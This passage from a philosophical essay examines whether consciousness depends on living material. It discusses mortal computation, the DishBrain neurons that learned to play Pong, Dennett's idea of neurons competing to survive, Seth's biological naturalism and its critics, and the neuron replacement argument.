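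The evolved circuit depends on a particular piece of silicon, but it is not alive. It uses electricity without having to do anything to obtain it. If it confuses the two tones, its score falls, but the silicon is not damaged. Showing that minds depend on their material would therefore not be enough to show that they depend on life.

### Computation that dies with its hardware

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in 2022 for computation that can't be separated from the hardware it runs on. Ordinary software is immortal in this sense, because a copy can run on a new machine if the old one breaks. Hinton suggested giving this up to save energy. Manufacturers could then make cheap chips that differ slightly from one another, and each chip would learn weights suited to its own physical properties. Those weights would be useless on any other chip, so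 what a chip had learned would be lost when it broke.

Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, set out the energy argument in more detail. By Landauer's principle, the energy *E* needed to erase one bit satisfies

$$E \ge k_B\,T \ln 2$$

where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary computers use far more, partly because they store numbers in one place and do arithmetic in another. According to Ororbia and Friston, moving data between separate memory chips and the processor takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic itself. On that figure, about 99 per cent of the energy for such a calculation goes on transport. In a brain, the synapses both store what the animal has learned and take part in the processing, and some experimental chips work similarly.

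This is a strong argument for doing arithmetic inside the memory, but a weaker one for mortality. A chip could process data where it stores them and still let an engineer copy its weights to an identical chip, so mortality saves something extra only when chips no longer have to be identical.

Seth emphasises the energy computers use to correct errors. A computer must constantly fix small errors to keep every 1 and 0 intact, because otherwise the same program would give different results on different machines. This takes more energy as programs become more complex. Brains use very little energy, so Seth concludes that they can't be carrying out immortal computations, meaning ones that can move between machines. If brains compute at all, their computations are probably mortal and tied to living tissue. Conventional AI is built on the assumption that software can move freely between machines,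 so it would be the wrong kind of system to have whatever consciousness depends on. Seth finds this argument interesting because even someone who thinks the mind is a computation could accept it.

*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) uses a formal proof to reach a similar result. It argues that if computational functionalism is true, consciousness is a mortal computation and can't be a program. The paper treats this as an initial reason to doubt that any current AI is conscious, but leaves open whether immortal computations could realise a mortal one.

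An ordinary computer might simulate the brain's mortal computations using more energy. Seth answers that the simulation would carry out different computations and might not be exact. The objection about exactness is weak because, as Godfrey-Smith points out, a neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same stimulus. A simulation that stayed within this natural variation would differ from the brain no more than the brain's own responses differ from one another.

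Seth's other point, that the computations would be different, is stronger, but it leaves open which differences matter. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies that a simulation can lack the brain's substance and still physically have the organisation that consciousness requires. The energy argument gives a good reason why evolution would not have produced brains that work like digital computers, but it can't settle this question, because a system that used more energy might still be conscious.

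### Needs without life

Ororbia and Friston require a mortal computer to be tied to its hardware and to have a boundary, needs (such as avoiding overheating) that guide its actions, and something like a metabolism that keeps important conditions within limits. It must also learn and change its own structure by lowering free energy, the quantity Seth uses to describe how organisms stay intact. Its designers must develop its software and hardware together. Thompson's circuit does not meet this definition because it has no needs. Man and colleagues' network has something like a need, but its software can run on any computer.

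Ororbia and Friston give the example of a dish of acidic solution containing a few platinum electrodes. When current flows, threads of iron form between the electrodes. A thread dissolves back into the acid unless it carries current. Over time the threads join into larger structures that absorb unstable neighbours. Networks that have grown steadily for longer dissolve more slowly and recover faster when the current returns. When its builders rewarded certain responses, the device grew structures that acted as sensors.

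The process that sustains one of these threads is also the process it takes part in, which isn't true of the units in Jin and Li's network. No separate program checks whether the thread has been useful and then deletes it. Even so, few people would call the threads alive, since they don't make a membrane that encloses them and the current comes from outside. Real material stakes, like dependence on one piece of hardware, can therefore occur without life.

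### Neurons that play Pong

DishBrain, a system from the Melbourne company Cortical Labs, connects a layer of living neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues took some of the neurons from mouse embryos and grew others from human stem cells. They placed roughly 800,000 mouse cells or a million human cells on a chip covered with tiny electrodes.

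Eight electrodes stimulated the culture to indicate the ball's position. The location of the stimulation gave the ball's height, and its frequency, between 4 and 40 pulses a second, gave further information about the position. The computer recorded two other areas, where activity in one moved the paddle up and activity in the other moved it down. After a hit, all the electrodes gave the same brief, regular stimulation. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball started again in a random direction. The researchers expected this to work because the free energy principle implies that neurons should act to avoid unpredictable input.

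They analysed 399 sessions, comparing the first five minutes of play with the following fifteen:

| What moved the paddle | Sessions | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | Yes |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Yes |
| Neurons with no information about the game | 42 | No |
| A chip with fluid but no cells | 80 | No |
| Random numbers from a computer | 38 | No |

At first, the human neurons did worse than the mouse neurons, the empty chips and the random numbers, but they ended slightly ahead of the mouse neurons. In the last fifteen minutes, both kinds of neuron did better than all the controls. Human kidney cells, which are not electrically active, did not learn.

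The researchers ran a further 486 sessions to test the role of feedback. Some cultures got the usual stimulation after hits and misses. Others got silence instead before the ball restarted. In a third condition, the ball bounced back after a miss and play continued. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved during a session, although those given silence did better than those in the third condition.

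The experiments make it hard to attribute the improvement to chance or to the paddle moving more. But only 20 cultures played the 239 sessions with informed neurons, so many of the sessions were not independent of each other. Kagan and colleagues also acknowledge that the pattern of stimulation differed between conditions. They suggest giving cultures stimulation unrelated to their play, which would help show whether the neurons respond to the consequences of their actions or just to being stimulated. The learning was also short-lived, since the cultures seemed to start from scratch in each session.

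### The dispute over "sentience"

The title of the 2022 paper says that the neurons "exhibit sentience", a word many readers take to mean having feelings. Kagan and colleagues defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. When the paper came out, the Science Media Centre published comments from an expert who described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty researchers objected to the claim that the cultures showed intelligent and sentient behaviour, and called the negative reaction among scientists legitimate.

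The DishBrain team replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) that they had meant to make the word "sentience" less grand. Work on the free energy principle gives technical meanings to several everyday words. "Surprise", for example, is just a measure of improbability. The team proposed that future papers include glossaries and that the field agree on standard definitions.

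An author may define "sentient" for a technical purpose, but this definition is too broad to establish whether something has experiences. It would also include Edelman's robot Darwin VII, which responded to sights and sounds through adaptive internal processes. The Pong results show that cultured neurons can change their activity in response to feedback. They provide no evidence about whether the neurons feel anything, and the critics were right to expect the word to mislead.

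### Who keeps the neurons alive

Cortical Labs now sells the CL1, a machine that keeps human neurons alive on a chip and lets customers send programs to them. It costs $35,000 and has been used with another video game, Doom (TechSpot, *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*, 2026). *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) continues research on the original system, comparing its cultures with deep reinforcement learning to see which learns more from limited experience.

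In August 2026 a rack of 20 CL1 units began operating at the National University of Singapore. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives a total of 16 million neurons, or 800,000 per unit, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives about 200,000 per unit, which would make four million. Nexithon Technologies adds that the units keep their cells alive for six months and that nobody has published a benchmark to support the claim that they save energy.

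Two further demonstrations followed in October. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Bronwyn Thompson, 2026) reports that Cortical Labs linked 15 units and found that they performed better on learning tasks together. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) describes a robot that, despite the title, cultured neurons only steer and do not power.

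These cultured neurons meet the strictest requirements that biological naturalists set for single cells. They take in nutrients, build and repair their own membranes, and die if this stops. If Chintaluri and Vogels are right, the neurons' spikes may also help keep them alive. Nobody can copy a culture to another chip the way they can copy a program. The cultures therefore depend on their particular material, as Thompson's circuit does, but they also produce themselves, which his circuit does not.

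What the neurons do in the game, however, does not affect whether they live. They get four seconds of noise each time the paddle misses the ball, but the researchers change the fluid that feeds them whether it hits or misses. The researchers also gave some of the human cultures a survival factor from the same family as nerve growth factor, so these neurons did not need a target to supply it. Cortical Labs says on its *Cortical Cloud* page that it continuously monitors the cells' health for customers who rent access to them.

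A wild animal has to find food with the same brain that the food sustains. In DishBrain, each neuron can die, but the culture receives nutrients whatever its score, so it loses nothing by playing badly. Its cells are still alive, like those of a patient fed through a tube, which also turn the food into living tissue. If the researchers made the supply of nutrients depend on the score, the neurons' survival would depend on how the culture played, although the researchers would still be the ones who decided that hitting a ball earns food.

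## Whether the competition matters or the living material

The neurons in DishBrain are alive, but researchers feed them regardless of how well they play. The units in Jin and Li's network are not alive, but each unit's place in the network depends on its past activity. If experience requires parts that compete to survive, Jin and Li have copied something that DishBrain lacks, but only the neurons could have experience if it requires living material. The case for competition comes from a functionalist.

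### Why a computer has nothing to care about

In his 1978 book *Brainstorms*, Daniel Dennett tried to explain intelligence without putting an equally intelligent "little man" inside the head. He divided the work among a committee of simpler agents, then divided each agent's work again, until the last ones did nothing harder than pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine could do. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) still considers this basically right but regrets that it made the brain look like a cooperative bureaucracy.

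Dennett points out that engineers design computers so that a part's needs have almost nothing to do with how well it does its job. The power supply serves every circuit, and "no circuit risks starving". Programs may bid for processor time, but a program that loses just waits its turn. He suspects that people dimly sense this when they say that a computer could never care about anything. In his view, a computer doesn't have to care because its parts face no risks or opportunities, and silicon is as suitable a material for caring as any other.

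Most cells in the body probably do routine jobs without competing, like sterile worker ants, but Dennett came to think that brain cells compete for energy and raw materials in something like a market. In his account, neurons win by connecting well and contributing to influential patterns of activity, and chemicals such as dopamine serve as currency. He doesn't think that neurons are conscious: "If individual neurons are conscious then so is athlete's foot." Their competition matters to him because he thinks it underlies the emotions and the way emotions control a person's mind.

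Nothing in this account requires cells, so an artificial economy of units could in principle supply what a computer lacks. Jin and Li's network partly does this, because a unit disappears if the others stop using it. But its units compete only for a number, and the computer runs them all in the same way, as Dennett describes. The units also aren't "highly competent agents", which is what Dennett calls neurons. The agents in Baum's Hayek machine fit that description better, since they bid for the right to act and can go bankrupt.

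An engineer could make the competition physical by running each unit on its own small chip, with a battery that recharged only when other units used the chip's signals. An unused chip would run down and stop. Dennett's complaint that nothing in the machine risks starving would then hardly apply. In animals, a struggle for energy always occurs in living material, but this imaginary machine would have the struggle without the living material.

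In *Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism*, the philosopher Paul Thagard argues that unavoidable trade-offs between energy and information undermine the idea that a mind could run on many different materials. Such trade-offs may well limit which machines anyone can build. But the battery-powered chips could meet Dennett's condition even if they were inefficient, as long as they could run out of power.

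Dennett's argument has a factual gap. Neurons in the neck compete for a survival factor, but nobody has direct evidence that neurons in the cortex compete to survive, and his short essay cites no experiments. It is also unclear how competition between neurons would make a person care. An ant colony defends its nest although its workers, by Dennett's description, are selfless. If a whole can have something at stake without its parts competing, then caring doesn't require units that compete to survive, and a robot that had to find its own power might be just as capable of caring.

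### A cell that rearranges itself

The biologist Tecumseh Fitch finds the important difference inside the cell. His paper *Nano-intentionality* (Fitch, 2008) is about intentionality, the philosophical term for the way thoughts are about things. A map is about a city only because people use it that way, whereas a person's thought about the city doesn't seem to need an interpreter. Fitch traces this ability back to single cells with a nucleus, including neurons, which can rearrange their own material in response to damage, the location of nutrients, or what has happened to them before. He calls this goal-directedness "nano-intentionality". It is much simpler than thought, but he considers it a necessary building block, and he writes that no existing computer or computer component has it.

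Jin and Li's units don't meet this condition. Training changes a unit's weights in response to experience, but the weights are stored numbers, so the unit isn't rearranging its own material. The battery-powered chips would fail too, because they can't rebuild themselves when they run low. The iron threads that Ororbia and Friston describe come closer, since they grow or dissolve depending on the current, although they aren't alive. Fitch would have to explain what a cell's rearrangements have that the threads' lack. He could say that a cell's responses are far more varied, but that is only a difference of degree.

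An injured amoeba repairs itself, while a cloud doesn't restore itself after a disturbance in ways that make rain more likely. A sceptic might say that the goals exist only in the mind of the observer, and that an amoeba is perhaps merely well suited to surviving, as a dark cloud is well suited to producing rain without aiming to. That comparison misses the self-repair that Fitch is describing.

A more serious objection is that Fitch's account also relies heavily on ordinary functional organisation. A single cell's responsiveness is far from being a thought, and he explains how one leads to the other through networks of neurons that process information, which computers also do. A computer would then only need to copy the cell's responsiveness, and a program could try to do so by simulating the cell's molecules. The simulated cell would rearrange its simulated parts in response to simulated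 damage. This would take an enormous amount of computing, since even an encounter between two proteins that lasts less than a millisecond takes a great deal of computing to simulate. But that is only a practical obstacle, and Fitch's claim covers only existing computers. His view excludes the simulated cell only if simulating such a process is not the same as having it.

### When a simulation is the real thing

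Seth thinks that a simulation usually falls short of the real thing. "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer," he writes. But he accepts that some simulations do produce the real thing. A computer actually plays a version of chess, for example, even if it works differently from a human player. In general, he holds, a simulation is guaranteed to produce the thing it simulates only if computation is sufficient for that thing. A perfect simulation of a brain would therefore be certain to have experiences only if computational functionalism were true.

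A simulated storm gets nothing wet, but that doesn't settle whether consciousness is more like rain or more like chess, which a computer can really play. A simulated calculator really adds, and a simulated games console really runs its games. Functionalists think consciousness is like these cases, and the storm example doesn't show that they are wrong.

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth also sees a near-contradiction in hoping to survive death as a very detailed simulation of one's brain. He argues that if the fine biological detail matters, something other than computation probably matters too. This doesn't follow, because the detail might matter by changing the computation, just as one wrong digit changes the result of a sum.

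Some functionalists reply that a simulated storm does make the simulated people in it wet. Seth answers that this assumes what it has to prove, because simulated people could feel wet only if computation were enough for experience. The idea that everyone may be living in a computer simulation depends on the same assumption, which its best-known proponent, Nick Bostrom, states openly. Seth points out that if the assumption is false, people can infer from being conscious that they are not simulated.

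Seth's answer works against the usual form of the reply. In a more careful version without the people, simulated rain fills simulated rivers, which flood simulated fields. Nobody has to feel anything for this to be true. But it shows only that a simulation can preserve how a storm's parts affect one another, which Seth never denied. The two sides still disagree about whether preserving those relations is enough for experience.

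The competition between software units is as real as the addition in a calculator, because the program divides a fixed supply and removes the losers. The starvation isn't real, because no unit runs out of energy, and Jin and Li's program doesn't even simulate the decline that comes before a neuron's death. A more detailed program could calculate how a cell fails as its ATP runs out, but Seth would treat that calculation like the simulated storm. Supporters of integrated information theory would consider only the physical causes and effects in the computer, not the competition or the starvation.

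Seth allows that what looks like a property of living material may turn out to be a pattern of organisation among smaller components. He would accept a functional description at that level if it still described what makes something alive. If he is right, he and a functionalist could agree that organisation matters and disagree only about how fine-grained it has to be. Jin and Li's nutrient rule copies organisation at the level of whole neurons, while Seth would look for it among the molecules inside them.

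### If life itself is computation

Seth's examples treat life as something that a computer can simulate but not produce, like rain and unlike chess. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google disagree. According to *Only what is alive can be conscious*, they argue that "life is inherently computational" and that natural and artificial intelligence follow the same rules of self-organisation to reproduce, grow and heal. They don't claim that AI can be conscious, but they see a path in that direction.

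In its strongest sense, their claim would combine with Seth's own rule to make simulated life real. The lizard in a growing NCA would really heal, and a starved unit would really die. But the claim could also mean only that every living thing computes, for instance when a cell uses its genes to make proteins, and not that every such computation is alive. Only the stronger claim would make deleting a unit a death, and even in the protein example the cell needs raw materials as well as genes.

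A process isn't a computation just because someone can compute what it will do. Seth uses the cognitive scientist Tim van Gelder's example of the governor that controls a steam engine's speed. As the engine speeds up, two heavy balls swing outwards and partly close a valve, which lets less steam through. The governor does this without calculating anything, even though an engineer can calculate how it will move. Much of what goes on in a cell may also happen without computation.

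Another difficulty is that deletion, if it counts as death, is permanent only when no backup exists. Jin and Li could restore a deleted unit from a saved copy, whereas a dead animal stays dead, which is much of the reason that dying matters to it. A functionalist might reply that a patient whose heart stops is in danger even if doctors restart it. But the patient is in danger because the doctors might fail, and a unit with a reliable backup doesn't face that risk.

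In *Block Diagram*, published by Antikythera, Agüera y Arcas writes that prediction underlies intelligence at every scale, from bacteria to brains. He distinguishes simple experience, including pain and hunger, from a more demanding kind of consciousness in which a creature models itself. He thinks simple experience appears to exist in all living things. If that is true, and the strong claim about life is too, then the simulated plants in Biomaker feel something like hunger when their nutrients run low. Agüera y Arcas doesn't draw this conclusion in *Block Diagram*, and many people would see it as a reason to doubt one of the premises.

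Seth also treats prediction as central, yet he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about computers. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes Seth's biological naturalism but thinks prediction is the wrong basis for it. He accepts that many animals may perceive by predicting, but denies that animals act in order to make their sensations more predictable.

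Godfrey-Smith's main example is the male funnel-web spider, which can live in its den for decades and ambush passing prey, but has to leave to mate. If it stayed, it would avoid surprises and keep its body in good condition, but it would have no offspring. Seth has answered similar cases by saying that an organism must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a matter of keeping things the same.

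He adds the case of corals, which release their eggs and sperm into the sea. A coral never finds out whether it timed this well, so good timing can't make its later sensations more predictable. Saying that the population registers the result, because genes for good timing spread, makes "prediction" only a metaphor, which no longer explains what any individual coral does.

These cases also count against the view that only survival is at stake for an organism. A unit that only maintained its nutrient level would be like a spider that never left its den. The plants in Biomaker do more than that, because they spend nutrients on seeds.

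### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In the neural replacement argument, which doesn't depend on simulated worlds, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts. Each part responds to every input exactly as the original neuron did, so the person's behaviour can't change. If silicon can't support experience, the person's experience must fade or vanish during the process, even though the person keeps saying that everything looks normal.

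*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* distinguishes the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the neuron-replacement argument from a fallacy it can resemble, that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains someone removes. Chalmers accepts that experience could fade by degrees, but he finds the intermediate stages hard to believe. Halfway through the replacement, someone might stare at a bright red wall, experience only a faint pink, and sincerely judge it to be bright red. In another version, a switch passes control back and forth between the brain and a silicon copy. The person's experience would then change repeatedly without them noticing, even while they paid close attention to it.

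Ned Block objected that the argument begs the question, since anyone who thinks the material matters will expect experience to change. He has since changed his mind about this objection. Seth also points out that people often fail to notice changes in what they see. But the experiments showing this usually involve changes that people weren't attending to, whereas the person in Chalmers's example is looking straight at the wall.

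Godfrey-Smith's better answer is that the surgeons couldn't make such parts. A neuron's activity depends on metabolism, electrical fields and very precise timing. A silicon part would differ in these respects, so the person would sooner or later behave differently too. The puzzle of experience changing while behaviour stayed the same would then not arise.

Seth reports that the philosopher Rosa Cao extends this answer by arguing that the brain's functions evolved to rely on many accidental features of the cells that carry them out. Nitric oxide, for example, spreads so freely that silicon replacements would have to detect it in an impractically large number of places. Seth adds that if some spikes protect the neuron that fires them, its replacement would need a silicon metabolism.

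Seth's last step goes too far. The replacement has to fire when the original would have fired, and it could do that by calculating the state of the original's metabolism, without having a metabolism itself. The calculation would be difficult and probably never exact, but real neurons vary too, so a close approximation might be good enough.

Godfrey-Smith and Cao weaken the argument as a case for conscious silicon, because nobody has shown that even approximate parts are possible. But they do not refute Chalmers's own conclusion, which is only that two systems with the same fine-grained organisation would have the same experiences. That could be true even if only living neurons could have the right organisation.

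In a developing brain, a perfect replacement for a neuron would also have to die at the right moment, because a young neuron's death leaves more survival factor for its neighbours and so affects how the brain develops. An ordinary artificial unit would be a poor substitute because it never dies. A unit in Jin and Li's network can at least starve, although a real replacement would have to take up molecules from living tissue. A functionalist can therefore treat the risk of dying as part of a neuron's function, and on that view Jin and Li have copied a small part of that function.

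### What biological naturalists still have to show

*Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, divides biological naturalism into two views. The first holds that computers lack something biological, such as a metabolism, and so can never match some general ability that consciousness requires. The second holds that a computer could match every such ability and still not be conscious, because consciousness requires low-level processes that the computer doesn't have.

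Defenders of the ability view have to identify an ability, show that consciousness requires it, and show that computers can't achieve it. Schwitzgebel argues that if frogs are conscious, these defenders would have to hold that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog's behaviour and general mental abilities. Computers are still not very good at acting in a complex physical world, but he expects they might become good at it.

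The fine-detail view avoids this problem, but it implies that two creatures could learn, talk, cooperate and plan equally well although only one of them was conscious. Consciousness would then seem to play no important role in the mind. Schwitzgebel also argues that intelligent life has plausibly evolved elsewhere in many different materials, and that it would be a strange coincidence if only the chemistry found on Earth produced experience. Anyone who accepts that aliens with a different chemistry could be conscious needs a reason to exclude computer chips. Seth can reply that the aliens would be alive and the chips would not, but he then has to explain why being alive matters.

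On the ability view, starving a network's units would matter if it gave the network an ability that other networks lack. Jin and Li's results offer little sign of this, since with plain gradient descent their nutrient rule did only slightly better than removing the same number of units at random. On the fine-detail view, even a large improvement would be irrelevant, because the missing processes happen at a much smaller scale than a unit.

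Schwitzgebel also doubts that self-production separates living things from machines. *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025) describes an imaginary solar-powered robot that moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its parts together, so it falls apart if it loses power. It orders replacements for faulty parts, rejects fakes and installs the rest. If acid in its surroundings eats away its shell, it keeps renewing the coating. Schwitzgebel considers this robot minimally autopoietic. He answers the objection that it doesn't make its own parts by noting that people also depend on vitamins their bodies can't make.

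This comparison is weak because a human body takes in a few ready-made ingredients but builds its own proteins and membranes from simpler molecules, while the robot receives finished legs. Schwitzgebel makes a stronger point when he quotes Maturana and Varela, who wrote that a machine's organisation specifies the relations between its components and not the components' properties. If so, their concept doesn't exclude any material, and Seth needs some other reason to tie it to living matter. But Schwitzgebel also thinks one could argue that his desktop computer is already minimally autopoietic. Jin and Li's network might also meet so loose a standard, since it keeps replacing dead units, and that is a good reason to want a stricter one.

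Kleiner sees a dilemma for anyone who ties consciousness to a particular property of life. Engineers already use predictive processing in AI systems, design chips that work in continuous time, and build robots with bodies. A biological naturalist who chooses one of these properties may soon have to count machines as alive, while one who looks for a property that machines lack may have to choose a new one whenever engineers reproduce it.

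Kleiner's solution is to define biological naturalism without mentioning life. He first broadens functionalism into the view that being able to feel pain, for example, means having a kind of organisation that some mathematical description captures, whether or not that description is a computer program. Biological naturalism then becomes the claim that no such description exists. This escapes the dilemma, but it excludes much of what biological naturalists believe. Seth allows that artificial life could be conscious, whereas Kleiner's definition rules out consciousness in anything that people can build from a formal description alone. Godfrey-Smith's proposal about brain rhythms might not count as biological naturalism, since researchers could write equations for the rhythms. Jin and Li's equations describe their network completely, so on this definition no amount of competition among its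 units could make it conscious.

The commentary *Steam-engine naturalism* objects to Seth's use of predictive processing, active inference and the free energy principle to confine consciousness to living systems and to refute the possibility of artificial consciousness. Seth doesn't claim to have refuted that possibility. The objection to confining consciousness to living systems is stronger, partly because a process can have several of the properties that Seth emphasises without any connection to life. A steam-engine governor, for example, regulates an engine through a continuous physical process that isn't a computation, but it isn't alive.

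*Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth, argues that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what could be conscious. It points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and to unexpected abilities in very simple systems. If that is right, a network might be conscious whether or not its units can starve.

In *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, David Reichert, who trained in computational neuroscience, accepts that living things differ from computers in many ways but, like Leonard Dung, finds no explanation in Seth's article of why the differences matter for consciousness. Seth extends his account from the brain to every living cell, but has to narrow it again because he rejects biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious. Reichert suggests going back to the brain and looking for consciousness in its model of the world. He adds that machines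 could be conscious even if computational functionalism is false, because the material might matter and silicon might be a suitable one. In that case the battery-powered chips could be conscious, but they might not need to compete for power to be conscious.

Reichert's question applies to Dennett too. He identifies a real difference between neurons and circuits and connects it with caring, but he doesn't show that a creature without competing neurons would feel nothing. Most of the competition in which neurons die happens early in life, and adults go on having experiences long afterward. If competition matters to an adult's experience, it is probably the continuing competition for influence. An artificial network can have that without deleting any units, because training already strengthens some units' connections and weakens others'.
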